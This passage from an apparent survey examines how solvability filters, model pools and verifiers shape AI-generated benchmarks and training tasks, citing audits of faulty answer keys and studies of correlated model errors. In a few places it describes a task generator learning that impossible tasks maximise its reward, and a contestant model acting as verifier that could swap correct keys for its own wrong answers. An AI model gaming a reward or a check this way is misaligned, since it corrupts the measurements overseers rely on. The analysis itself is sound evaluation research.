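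Huang and colleagues also filter the questions before training the solver on them, keeping only those with three to seven matching answers. They describe this as implicit quality control, because widely scattered answers often indicate a badly posed question. When they removed the filter, the solver's average score fell from 49.1 to 47.4 on mathematics tests and from 31.2 to 26.7 on general reasoning. The filter also removes questions that are too easy, so these drops don't show how much of the benefit comes from excluding bad ones. The filter would keep the ambiguous question, because it has five matching answers.

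The accuracy of the answer keys fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds of training. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, the researchers measured this against a stronger language model. The solver's average score on the mathematics tests peaked at 49.1 after the third round and fell to 46.5 in the fourth. Unreliable keys may have contributed to this drop, but the timing alone doesn't establish the cause.

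Selvendran and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, added a small pool of models to R-Zero, arguing that a question can look easy just because it suits one solver's biases. The pool has one Qwen model at two randomness settings and a Llama model. Each of the three answers ten times, and the generator earns a bonus when their most common answers differ. After one round, the solver trained on the resulting questions scored 1.34 points higher on average on three sets of competition mathematics and 0.6 points lower on an easier set.

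However, the bonus rewards disagreement among the three versions, whether or not the task is solvable. It is zero if all three agree, 0.58 of the maximum if one differs, and largest if all three give different answers, in which case at most one can be right. Using a pool protects against unsolvable tasks only if the reward depends on whether the pool solves them.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of training to open-ended tasks such as creative writing, where a third model, the judge, scores each response from 0 to 1. The generator's reward is 1 minus the solver's average score, minus a penalty for repetition. The only other check is that the task has the required format. A request for the secret string would pass this check and receive close to the maximum reward if the judge scored the failed answers correctly.

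Before training the solver, Chu and colleagues select the tasks on which its scores vary most. This would probably remove the secret-string task, since all answers to it would score about equally badly. But the selection happens after the generator's training and doesn't affect its reward, so the generator has already learned that impossible tasks are rewarded.

J-Zero's solver nonetheless kept improving through ten rounds, while R-Zero's peaked after two in the same comparison. Chu and colleagues attribute this mainly to continued training of the judge, because gains levelled off after about three rounds when they kept the judge fixed. These results measure only how good the trained solver is, and a system can train a good solver even when many of the tasks it generates are unsuitable for a test.

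### Checking validity before measuring difficulty

*BenchEvolver* (2026) describes a system that makes existing programming problems harder, and checks that a new problem is valid before measuring its difficulty.

1. A model changes the existing problem's solution so that the original approach no longer works.
2. It writes a new problem statement and tests to fit, and runs the new solution to get the expected outputs.
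3. A second solution, written from the statement alone, uses slow exhaustive search. A model that also sees only the statement works out the answers to the examples. If the results disagree, the system tries up to three repairs, then rejects the problem.
4. Models in a panel attempt the problem four times each. The system accepts it if it is harder than the original and its difficulty doesn't come from vague wording or artificial complications.

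With GPT-5.4-mini as the generator, an AI reviewer judged 97.7% of the accepted problems valid, compared with 79.3% for a version that wrote the problem statement first. Step 4 sets no minimum solve rate, so the system can accept a problem that every panel model fails. The evidence that such a problem is valid then comes from the checks in step 3. Those checks would have caught the wrong answer key in the remainder problem if the second solution did not repeat the mistake.

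LiveCodeBench-Plus, a benchmark built from these problems, adds human review and requires each problem to have an average pass rate between 0.05 and 0.75 across eight models. Each model makes four attempts, so a problem needs between 2 and 24 successes out of 32, and the minimum of two can come from a single model. The benchmark then reports scores for the same eight models, so each model's successes help determine which problems are included.

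The choice of panel also affects what the generator searches for. *BenchEvolver* excluded Claude models from the panel because they scored slightly lower than the others, and including them might have steered the search towards failures specific to Claude. The hard problems also seem to be hard for other models. Pass rates fell by about 42 points on average for the two panel models used in the search and by 41 for the six other models. However, four of those six come from the same developers as the panel models, and the drops for the other two differed greatly, at 60.5 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 15.8 for Qwen-3.7-Max.

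### Objective or filter

The systems differ in what they reward and in how they guard against invalid tasks.

| System | What the generator aims for | Guard against invalid tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED (Dennis and colleagues) | Antagonist does better than protagonist | Reward of zero for impossible tasks |
| R-Zero (Huang and colleagues) | Solver's answers are split | Weak filter on agreement |
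| Disagreement bonus (Selvendran and Zhang) | Different models give different answers | None in the bonus |
| J-Zero (Chu and colleagues) | Low scores from the judge | Format check, then selection by spread of scores |
| *BenchEvolver* | Lower pass rates on the panel | Independent solutions checked before difficulty |

*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system that trains a single model to both propose and solve programming tasks. The system runs code to construct valid tasks and check answers, so it depends less on the model's own judgement than R-Zero does.

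The main argument for rewarding solvability is efficiency. Dennis and colleagues criticize an earlier method that built many levels, tested every player on each and discarded levels outside a hand-chosen range. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) notes a similar inefficiency in R-Zero, whose filter needs extra attempts by the solver for every candidate. With 8,000 candidates and ten answers each, the solver must produce 80,000 answers per round. A generator that learns to write solvable tasks should waste fewer attempts, although calculating its reward also requires solvers to attempt each candidate.

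Adding a bonus for solvability can still leave an impossible task with a higher reward than a solvable one. Suppose the generator's reward is the target's failure rate plus half the pool's median pass rate. With the invented figures above, the secret string scores 1 + 0 = 1, and the equation scores 0.75 + 0.19 = 0.94. Subtracting the target's pass rate from the pool's avoids this, because a task that nobody solves then scores zero.

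Even a well-designed reward only changes which tasks the generator tends to write. It doesn't guarantee that any particular task is solvable, so a filter is still useful. The generator may have learned to exploit the habits of the models that determine its reward, so the filter should ideally use models from different families.

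## Tasks that no model in the pool solves

The solvability filter's main drawback is that it discards sound tasks that are too hard for the pool. Pass rates can't distinguish these tasks from broken ones, because every model scores zero on both.

The toy pool admitted the equation with *u* and *v*, but a pool of only models like D and E would have rejected it. A model that hasn't learned the method would keep failing no matter how many attempts it got, just as it would on a task with a wrong answer key.

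What a row of zeros means therefore depends on the candidates. Let *b* be the share of candidates that are broken, and *h* the share of sound candidates that are too hard for the pool. If the pool fails every broken task and solves all the other sound ones, the broken share of the unsolved tasks is

*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*) × *h*).

Suppose 30% of candidate tasks are broken. If 5% of the sound tasks are too hard for the pool, 90% of the unsolved tasks are broken, and rejecting them all discards few sound ones. If 80% of the sound tasks are too hard, only 35% of the unsolved tasks are broken, so most of the tasks the filter rejects are sound.

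### Audits of tasks that models fail

Some of the best evidence that unsolved tasks are often broken comes from programming. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks, each based on a problem report from an open-source Python project. A model sees the report and the code and writes a fix, which is checked with hidden tests from the project. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

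The engineers found serious faults in 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool display Python's type hints, but the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a working fix with a different function name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked behaviour missing from the description. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, while the tests covered three. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

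A solvability filter is meant to remove tasks like these. But the audit doesn't show how much more common faults are among failed tasks, because OpenAI reports no comparable review of the other 362 tasks. The sample also includes tasks that o3 solved in some runs, so 59.4% is not the fault rate for tasks it never solved.

The audit also shows that a task can be flawed even if a model solves it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter. A pool of models that could recall such details would admit the task, even though a target model that couldn't would fail it.

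Models also passed broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a later test with 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4% of the tasks broken, while engineers put the share at 34.1%. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks. Adding either share to that pass rate gives more than 100%, so the model must have passed some broken tasks, at least 7.7% of the set by the first count and 14.4% by the second. Some of the broken tasks had tests so incomplete that a partial fix could pass, and a solvability filter would readily admit those.

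Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, generated programming-contest problems to train smaller models and discarded any problem on which GPT-5 passed none of the tests. They set the expected output for each test input by running several candidate programs and taking the most common result. The filter removed about 36.9% of the problems. The researchers assume that a model as capable as GPT-5 fails every test only when a problem is ambiguous or incomplete.

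That is plausible for this kind of task, because a hard contest problem usually comes with some small test inputs that even a slow program can handle, whereas a badly described input format makes every test fail. Wu and colleagues support the rule with a human audit of 150 tasks from the training set, 90% of which were well-defined, but the audit gives no error rate for the discarded problems. Relying on one solver also means that a valid problem could be mistaken for a faulty one because of a weakness specific to GPT-5. This matters less for training data, where a lost problem is easy to replace, than for a test of the most capable models.

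### What the wrong answers reveal

Pass rates ignore which wrong answers the models gave. In the remainder problem with the wrong key, the four strongest models all answered 9, and only the weakest ever matched the key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for this pattern in the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, most of them a choice between two or four options. They extended the Rasch formula to

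chance of matching the key = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a* × (ability − difficulty))).

Here *c* is the chance for a very weak model, *d* is the chance for a very strong one, and *a* controls how sharply the chance changes with ability. The method has three steps.

1. Estimate each model's ability, using only questions on which generally better models do better.
2. Fit the formula to each question twice, once with *d* = 1, so that a strong enough model always matches the key, and once with *d* = 0, so that it never does.
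3. Compare how well the two versions explain the answers. If the version with *d* = 0 fits better, flag the question, because stronger models tend to move away from its key.

GPT-5.4 judged the answer key wrong or debatable for 81% of the 874 questions that the method flagged, and for 3% of the unflagged questions. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding the debatable ones, it judged 95% to have a wrong key. It read other models' arguments for and against each key first, so its judgements are not independent of the disagreement that the method measures. A mistake shared by the strongest models could cause errors in both the method's flags and GPT-5.4's judgements.

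The method can't be applied directly to a task that every model fails, because it needs differences between models. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 questions on which every language model, excluding specialized scoring models, gave the same answer. Most of these answers were correct, and the researchers separately examined those that disagreed with the answer key. The method also needs many models. With all 114 models, 98% of the 100 most suspicious questions had a wrong key, but with seven, at least as many as a typical baseline pool has, the figure fell to 71%.

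Even a large panel of models can't always distinguish a hard question from one with a wrong answer key. The method flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA, an expert-written science test, whose keys Land and Bikel assumed to be correct. On these six, weaker models seemed to guess, while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong answer. A wrong key produces the same pattern, so the researchers recommend reviewing flagged questions before changing anything.

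Evaluators with a small pool can still use the idea informally. If most of the models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is worth checking. If their answers are scattered, the task may be impossible or just very hard. For example, the models would all guess different secret strings, but weak models might also all give different answers to the equation with *u* and *v*.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

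FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how many sound tasks a filter can remove. The research organization Epoch AI released it in 2025 as a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, some of which could take experts weeks. Two are public samples, and Epoch tests models on the other 48. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a record of 13% (six problems) for GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% (18 problems) for the later GPT-5.4 Pro.

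When GPT-5 Pro set its record, evaluators could have applied a solvability filter that kept only problems solved by at least two of the three models Epoch compared at the time. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved five, and Grok 4 Heavy solved at most four. With at most 15 correct solutions in total, at most seven problems could have had two solvers. The filter would therefore have rejected at least 41 of the 48 problems, including at least 11 that GPT-5.4 Pro later solved. More attempts per problem might have let some of these pass.

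Many of the rejected problems would have been faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update of 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. So 19 of the original 50 (38%) were faulty, and 31 needed no correction. At least 29 of those 31 were among the 48 used for testing, so a filter that admitted at most seven problems would have rejected at least 22 that needed no correction.

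The corrections also account for part of the rise in scores. If no model could pass the 19 faulty problems as first written, the highest possible score on the original set was 62%, so GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was better than it looked. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, in January 2026 Epoch also found a fault in the grader for one problem, rechecked the models' earlier answers, and found that GPT-5.2 Pro and others had solved it but had been marked as failing.

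OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in use and to their solutions, so memorization could explain part of the rise from 13% to 38%. However, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back. The difference may be due to chance, since there are so few problems, but it gives no sign that access to the solutions helped that model.

As models improve, they solve more of the sound problems, so faulty ones make up a larger share of those left unsolved. If models could not pass any of the 19 faulty problems, these made up a little over 40% of the unsolved problems when GPT-5 Pro set its record and about 60% once GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 38%. A problem that every model fails is therefore more likely to be faulty if the pool is strong. This helps explain why failures by strong models exposed so many faults in routine programming tasks,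 and why treating such failures as a sign of faults would have worked poorly for research mathematics in 2025.

### MathDuels: checking disputed problems

*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a mathematics contest between models, uses a different safeguard that sets no minimum number of solvers.

1. Each of 19 models writes 30 problems with short mathematical answers. It first writes itself a prompt, then a problem, then a harder version of the problem.
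2. The other 18 models attempt each problem, and a program compares their answers with the author's.
3. If any solver disagrees with the author, a verifier model receives the problem, the author's answer, and the solvers' different answers with their reasoning. It decides whether the problem has a single well-defined answer and, if so, which answer is correct.
4. The system drops ill-posed problems. For the rest, the verifier's choice becomes the key.
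5. A Rasch model estimates the solvers' abilities and the problems' difficulties. An author's rating is the average difficulty of its problems, and a model's overall rating is the average of its ratings as author and solver.

The verifier excluded 11 of the 570 problems, leaving 559. A solvability filter that used the original answer keys would have rejected some of the remaining problems because their keys were wrong. For example, one problem from Kimi K2.5 was to count the subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 in which no two numbers differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. On a clock face, this means the chosen numbers must be at least three hours apart. There are 98 such subsets, but Kimi's key gave 199. Most of the solvers answered 98, which would have counted as a failure if the verifier had not corrected the key.

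Correcting keys could let an author earn a high rating by writing difficult problems that it can't solve. MathDuels therefore limits the credit for a problem when the author's key is wrong. The problem counts at its estimated difficulty or at the average difficulty of the author's problems with correct keys, whichever is lower. If that average is 1 on the Rasch scale, a problem of difficulty 3 with a wrong key counts as only 1.

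An excluded problem earns its author nothing but does the author little harm, because it is left out of the calculation. In the tournament by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, an author lost a point for each rejected question. Without such a penalty, an author may gain by submitting doubtful problems in the hope that the verifier accepts them.

Strong models wrote many of the hardest problems. Xu and colleagues looked at the three most accurate solvers, excluding the two newest models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one of the three failed on 27.6% of the problems written by the two newest models, compared with 8.0% of those written by the other 17. Part of the gap arises because the three solvers did not attempt their own problems, which are in the second group, but there are too few of these to explain much of it. The sample raises a more serious doubt, because the paper attributes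 275 problems to the two newest models without explaining why the total isn't 60, as it would be if each had written 30.

The comparison also doesn't show that a filter would lose 27.6% of the newcomers' problems. If the filter required at least two of the three older solvers to solve a problem, it would keep problems that only one of them failed. But the result suggests that the problems most at risk come from the strongest authors.

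### Reliance on one verifier

The verifier in MathDuels is GPT-5.4, which is also a contestant and has the highest rating as a solver. When its answer differs from the others, it decides which is correct, using evidence that includes its earlier reasoning. If it makes the same mistake twice, it can replace a correct answer key with its own wrong answer, which raises its score and lowers the scores of the models that were right.

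Xu and colleagues repeated the verification of 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with GPT-5.4 on whether to exclude a problem in 97.5% of cases. This is almost no evidence about whether the two models would exclude the same problems, because GPT-5.4 excluded only 11 problems in total. Even if all 11 were among the 414, a verifier that never excluded anything would have agreed with it 97.3% of the time.

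The evidence on choosing the correct answer is better. The two verifiers chose the same answer for 99.4% of the problems they both kept. The researchers checked the two disagreements by hand and found that each verifier had made one mistake. Both mistakes disappeared when each verifier made two more attempts and the researchers took the most common answer. But agreement can't reveal mistakes that both models make, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was also a contestant.

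A safer design would use several verifiers from developers with no model in the contest, and hide which model gave each answer. People could then check every exclusion and a random sample of the accepted problems. With 11 exclusions, this would take little work.

In the procedure as the study defines it, the verifier chooses among the solvers' answers. Read literally, this means that if no model solved a sound problem, the verifier would have to exclude it or accept a wrong answer, even though the problem's author had the correct one. Including the author's answer among the choices would fix this, but the verifier would still have to check a solution that no other model had found. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, but not always.

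### Whether the lost tasks are needed

One defence of the filter is that a test can rank strong models without tasks that the whole pool fails. In SKATE, questions written by four weaker models separated Sonnet 3.5 from Sonnet 4. MathDuels also supports this, because the 8.0% of problems from the other authors amounts to about 40 problems that at least one of the three older leaders failed to solve.

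The defence is sound for ranking, but easy tasks are an inefficient way to rank strong models. Suppose two targets differ by half a unit of ability on the Rasch scale. On tasks that the weaker one solves half the time, the stronger one solves 62%, and about 130 tasks make the gap twice its standard error. On tasks that the weaker one solves 98% of the time, the stronger one solves 98.8%, and the same precision takes about 2,100 tasks. If some quirk made the stronger model alone fail 16 or 17 of those 2,100 tasks, the gap would disappear.

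A ranking also doesn't show how far a model's ability extends. Two models might both solve 99% of the tasks an old pool can solve, while one solves 5% of Tier 4 and the other solves 90%. Measuring that difference requires harder tasks, so Wang and colleagues generated new ones for models outside their panel's range.

### Keeping unsolved tasks in a separate set

Evaluators can move unsolved tasks to a separate set that doesn't affect the main score instead of discarding them. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (Ok, Kang and Lee, 2026) uses a related method to shorten a collection of tests that combine images and text. It first removes questions that every model answered correctly but keeps those that every model failed, because future models might solve them. A later stage favours questions that distinguish between current models, so it can still drop the unsolved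 ones.

Ok and colleagues therefore released a second set of 1,653 questions that every current model family finds hard. Each question needs an average score of at least 0.10 across the models, which excludes questions that no model solves. This minimum does little to exclude questions that models only guess at in a four-option test, where guessing alone gives 0.25. The researchers have not tested whether the set will distinguish between future models.

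A set of unsolved tasks needs other evidence that its tasks are sound. The most reliable evidence is a proof that a computer can check. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. The test needs no answer key, which could contain errors. With a budget of $300 per problem, testing one model costs up to $20,400. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for a score of 3%.

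This works only for tasks with a precise formal statement, and a model could still earn credit for proving a badly translated conjecture. A program can certify other kinds of task, as Rana and Ivanov's constraint solver did for production planning.

Most other tasks need expert review, which is expensive and fallible. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, about 5,100 reviews in all. The later audit still found faults in 82 of the 500 tasks that had passed. For SWE-Bench Pro, an automated check of the instructions, tests and failed attempts first selected 286 suspicious tasks, and five engineers then reviewed each one. This took 1,430 reviews, while reviewing the whole set would have taken 3,655. Reviewing research mathematics would cost far more per task, since even understanding a problem can require a specialist.

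A simpler approach is to retest the unsolved tasks whenever a new model appears and consider admitting any that it solves. With 1,000 stored tasks and eight attempts each, a new model needs 8,000 attempts. A success is strong evidence that a task is solvable if the answer is hard to guess, but repeated tests give broken tasks more chances to pass by luck. In the earlier example with four-option questions, the strict rule admitted 39% of questions with wrong answer keys. Five independent retests would admit more than 90% of them.

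The evaluators should also keep the stored tasks private. Otherwise a later model may pass a task because its training data included the solution or, like GPT-5.2 in the SWE-bench audit, because it has memorized a detail missing from the instructions.

Adding stronger models to the pool avoids the need for a separate set, and the kind of model matters as much as the number of attempts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* compares the problems that different models solved over many runs. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. ChatGPT Agent, the only model in the comparison with web search, solved 14 such problems in 16 runs. Those 14 would have counted as unsolvable in a pool without search tools, however many attempts its models made.

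But a larger or stronger pool changes the test. Tasks that once failed now pass, others may exceed the difficulty ceiling, and scores from before and after the change are not comparable. The evaluators would have to repeat the admission procedure for all candidate tasks and retest the earlier targets. And if the target is the strongest model available, there is no stronger model to add.

In that case, the target's own success can show that a task is solvable. If it finds the ten-digit solution to the equation with *u* and *v*, no second solver is needed. But the evaluators can't simply move such tasks into the main test, because selecting tasks that the target solved would raise its score. They can separately report how many of the tasks the pool couldn't solve were solved by the target, without treating its failures on the rest as evidence of weakness.

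The generator should get no credit for an unsolved task until the task passes another check. If it gets credit as soon as a task enters the separate set, it can produce endless tasks that ask models to guess a secret string and get as much credit for each as for a new mathematical problem.

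## Models that resemble the pool

The requirement admits only tasks that the pool's models solve, so the admitted tasks tend to match the pool's strengths. A target with the same strengths will outscore an equally able target with different ones, even if every admitted task is sound and neither target wrote any of them.

### How filtering changes a target's score

Let *S* be the target's pass rate on a candidate task, and let *A* be 1 if the filter admits the task and 0 if it doesn't. The mean of *A* over all candidates is the admission rate. The target's average score is mean(*S*) on all candidates and mean(*S* × *A*) / mean(*A*) on the admitted ones. The second minus the first is

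(mean(*S* × *A*) − mean(*S*) × mean(*A*)) / mean(*A*).

The part in the outer brackets is the covariance of *S* and *A*, which is positive when the target does better on admitted tasks than on rejected ones. Filtering therefore changes the target's mean score by this covariance divided by the admission rate.

As an invented example, suppose half the candidate tasks suit the pool, and the pool admits 80% of those and 20% of the rest. It then admits half of all candidates, and four out of five admitted tasks suit it. Three target models that each solve half of all candidates get very different scores on the admitted tasks.

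| Target | Tasks that suit the pool | Other tasks | All candidates | Admitted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same strengths as the pool | 80% | 20% | 50% | 68% |
| Equally good at both | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Opposite strengths | 20% | 80% | 50% | 32% |

For the first target, mean(*S* × *A*) is ½ × 0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34. The covariance is 0.34 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.09, and dividing it by 0.5 gives the rise of 18 points.

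Filtering can raise scores without being unfair. If a fifth of the candidate tasks are broken and every target fails them, removing them turns a score of 40% into 50% and a score of 60% into 75%, and the ranking stays the same. The filter distorts a comparison when it affects the targets differently. The gap between two targets' scores changes by the covariance of admission with the difference between their pass rates, again divided by the admission rate.

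Real models differ enough in their strengths that filtering questions through a pool could change their ranking. *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 362 questions, each of which required searching a large collection of workplace documents and calculating a number. Gemini-3.1-Pro answered 72% of the business questions and 51% of the law questions correctly, while GPT-5.5 answered 38% and 63%. On a test with equal numbers of business and law questions, Gemini would lead by 62% to 50%. If a pool that was better at law admitted four law questions for every business question, GPT-5.5 would lead by 58% to 56%. The admission rates are invented, and the scores are imprecise because they come from only 50 business and 35 law questions.

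The size of the effect also depends on how strict the filter is. If *r* is the correlation between the target's success and admission, *s* is the standard deviation of its pass rate across tasks, and *a* is the admission rate, the change in score equals

*r* × *s* × √((1 − *a*) / *a*).

With *r* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.3, a filter that admits 90% of candidates raises the score by 2 points, and one that admits 10% raises it by 18. A stricter filter therefore gives more weight to the pool's particular strengths.

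### A difficulty ceiling pushes the other way

A ceiling removes the tasks that are easiest for the pool, so it lowers the scores of models that resemble the pool. Suppose the candidate tasks fall into three equal groups: those that no pool model can solve, those that some can solve, and those that all can solve. A target model that resembles the pool scores 10%, 50% and 90% on the three groups, while a target with unrelated strengths scores 50% on each.

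| Rule | Resembles the pool | Unrelated strengths |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 50% | 50% |
| Floor only | 70% | 50% |
| Ceiling only | 30% | 50% |
| Floor and ceiling | 50% | 50% |

The two effects cancel here only because the groups are equal in size. If 60% of the candidates were too hard for the pool and the other groups were 20% each, the first target would score 34% without a filter and 50% with both limits. The second would score 50% either way, so the 16-point difference between them would disappear with the filter. Phang and colleagues saw an extreme case of a ceiling's effect when a model fell in rank on a test that its own base model had filtered.

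### Two checks on difficulty filters

AGORA includes a direct check for this penalty. Guo and colleagues dropped every question that all three models in a panel answered correctly, which amounts to a ceiling of two solvers. The panel models, GPT-5.5 and two versions of DeepSeek-V4, also took the final test. To see whether the rule had disadvantaged them, the researchers gave 102 of the dropped questions to the two strongest models outside the panel. Gemini-3.1-Pro answered 92.2% correctly and GLM-5.1 answered 95.1%, compared with 59.4% and 50.0% on the final test, so the dropped questions were easy for strong models in general, not only for the panel.

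A small disadvantage may remain, because the panel models had answered all the dropped questions correctly. Gemini leads GPT-5.5 by 4.7 points on the final test but trails it by 7.8 points on the dropped sample. If dropped questions made up more than about 37% of the two sets combined, GPT-5.5 would lead overall. The true threshold is probably higher, since GPT-5.5 might fail some of the dropped questions on a second attempt.

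The check also covers only easy questions, but a solvability floor affects tasks that few models solve. Of the 362 final questions, 172 were solved by at most two of the eight models, including 56 that none solved. Panels that agree on which questions are easy may still disagree on which of these 172 are solvable.

For the other check, *DRBENCHER* replaced its filter model. The filter removes questions that a model can answer from memory or with search tools and code. With gpt-oss-120b as the filter model, 113 questions remained, and with the weaker Llama 4 Maverick, 193 did. The two sets share 89 questions, which are the 78.8% of the first set mentioned earlier but only 46% of the second.

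How much agreement this represents depends on the number of candidates. With 245 candidates, two unrelated filters that kept 113 and 193 questions would share about 89 by chance (113 × 193 / 245). With 1,000 candidates, they would share only about 22. *DRBENCHER* also reports that the answer keys matched on all 89 common questions, but a program computed the keys before the filter ran, so the match is not evidence about the filter.

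Neither check tested a floor, so the best available evidence on how one would work with different pools comes from studies of how closely models' errors resemble each other.

### How alike models' errors are

Filtering raises the target model's score when the target tends to solve the same tasks as the pool, because the covariance between their results is then positive. A task with a wrong answer key can also pass the filter if models tend to make the same mistakes and enough of the pool gives the answer in the key.

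*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.40 to 0.52 between two models' results on the same questions. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compared AI agents and people on questions about collections of documents. Agreement between agents of similar ability was roughly 0.4 to 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with lower values across model families. Agreement between people and agents was only 0.06 to 0.24, although their overall accuracy was similar.

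For the second kind, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question incorrectly (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*). On a leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another with 349 models and mostly ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

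Part of this agreement would arise even among unrelated models, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to correct for this. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong options were to models in general, and they counted only agreement beyond what this would produce. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the remaining agreement averaged 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.086 for the pairs whose writing was least alike.

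An error in the answer key can also make two correct models look as if they made the same mistake. This probably explains only a small part of the resemblance. In a study of rough numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), an audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible key errors, and removing them changed the average error per question by about the same percentage.

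The evidence is mixed on whether models make similar errors because they share a developer. On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. On the smaller one, models from the same company agreed only 2 points more often, while pairs of models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both failed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

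Some studies found little sign of family weaknesses. *RankLLM* (2026) reports a search for questions on which a single family accounted for more than 90% of the failures, with more accurate models' failures counting for more. In a group of 30 models, only 246 of 35,550 questions (0.69%) met this condition. But 90% is a demanding threshold, and the search did not look for questions that only one family solves, which are the ones a floor could admit unfairly. *Shared Item-Level Error* found no clear difference between model pairs from the same family and other pairs.

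The format of a test can also make models resemble each other. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, compared 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill, came from a preference for certain answer letters. The pattern depended on a single small model, and it followed the letter when the options were reordered. Pools should therefore be given multiple-choice options in varying order, as in SKATE.

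Ability itself seems to make models more alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. They used a measure of the form

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. This correction is necessary because two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree even if they have nothing in common. The corrected similarity still rose with accuracy. Evaluators therefore face an awkward choice, because a pool strong enough to admit hard tasks is also likely to consist of models that make similar mistakes.

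### Several similar models are fewer witnesses

A rule that requires two solvers treats the second as confirmation of the first. If the second model would have made the same mistake anyway, its success adds little. A formula from survey statistics expresses this as an effective number of independent models,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *n* is the number of models and *ρ* the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.391, so they counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of models would count as fewer than 2.6.

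Other panels gave similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for products in online shops. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 models on questions about images. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) had 16 models write interpretations of psychotherapy cases, which have no single right answer, and measured how much the texts differed in meaning.

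| Study | Size of panel | Effective number | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 2.2 | Errors |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 2.6 | Errors |
| Bugaud | 17 | 2.9 | Errors |
| Vega-Barbas and colleagues | 16 | 1.7 | Meaning of the texts |

The last figure is the hardest to interpret, because repeated runs of one model already gave 1.43. The studies also used different formulas, so only the general pattern is comparable.

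Models fail hard tasks together, and the formula counts this agreement as dependence. A filter relies on the same agreement, because every model in the pool should fail a broken task. An effective number of two therefore doesn't mean that evaluators could replace the pool with two models. To see how much of the correlation came from difficulty, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of the original correlation, though a question can be hard for models for reasons that people don't notice.

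Dependence is most harmful when a wrong answer key reflects a common mistake. In the earlier example with five models and four attempts each, an attempt matched a faulty key 5% of the time, and the rule requiring two models to succeed twice each admitted 0.19% of broken tasks. Suppose instead that every pool model matches the key 40% of the time on one broken task in ten, and only about 1% of the time on the rest. The average is still about 5%, but the rule now admits 84% of the tasks with the common mistake. Those tasks alone are 8.4% of all broken tasks, more than forty times the share admitted before.

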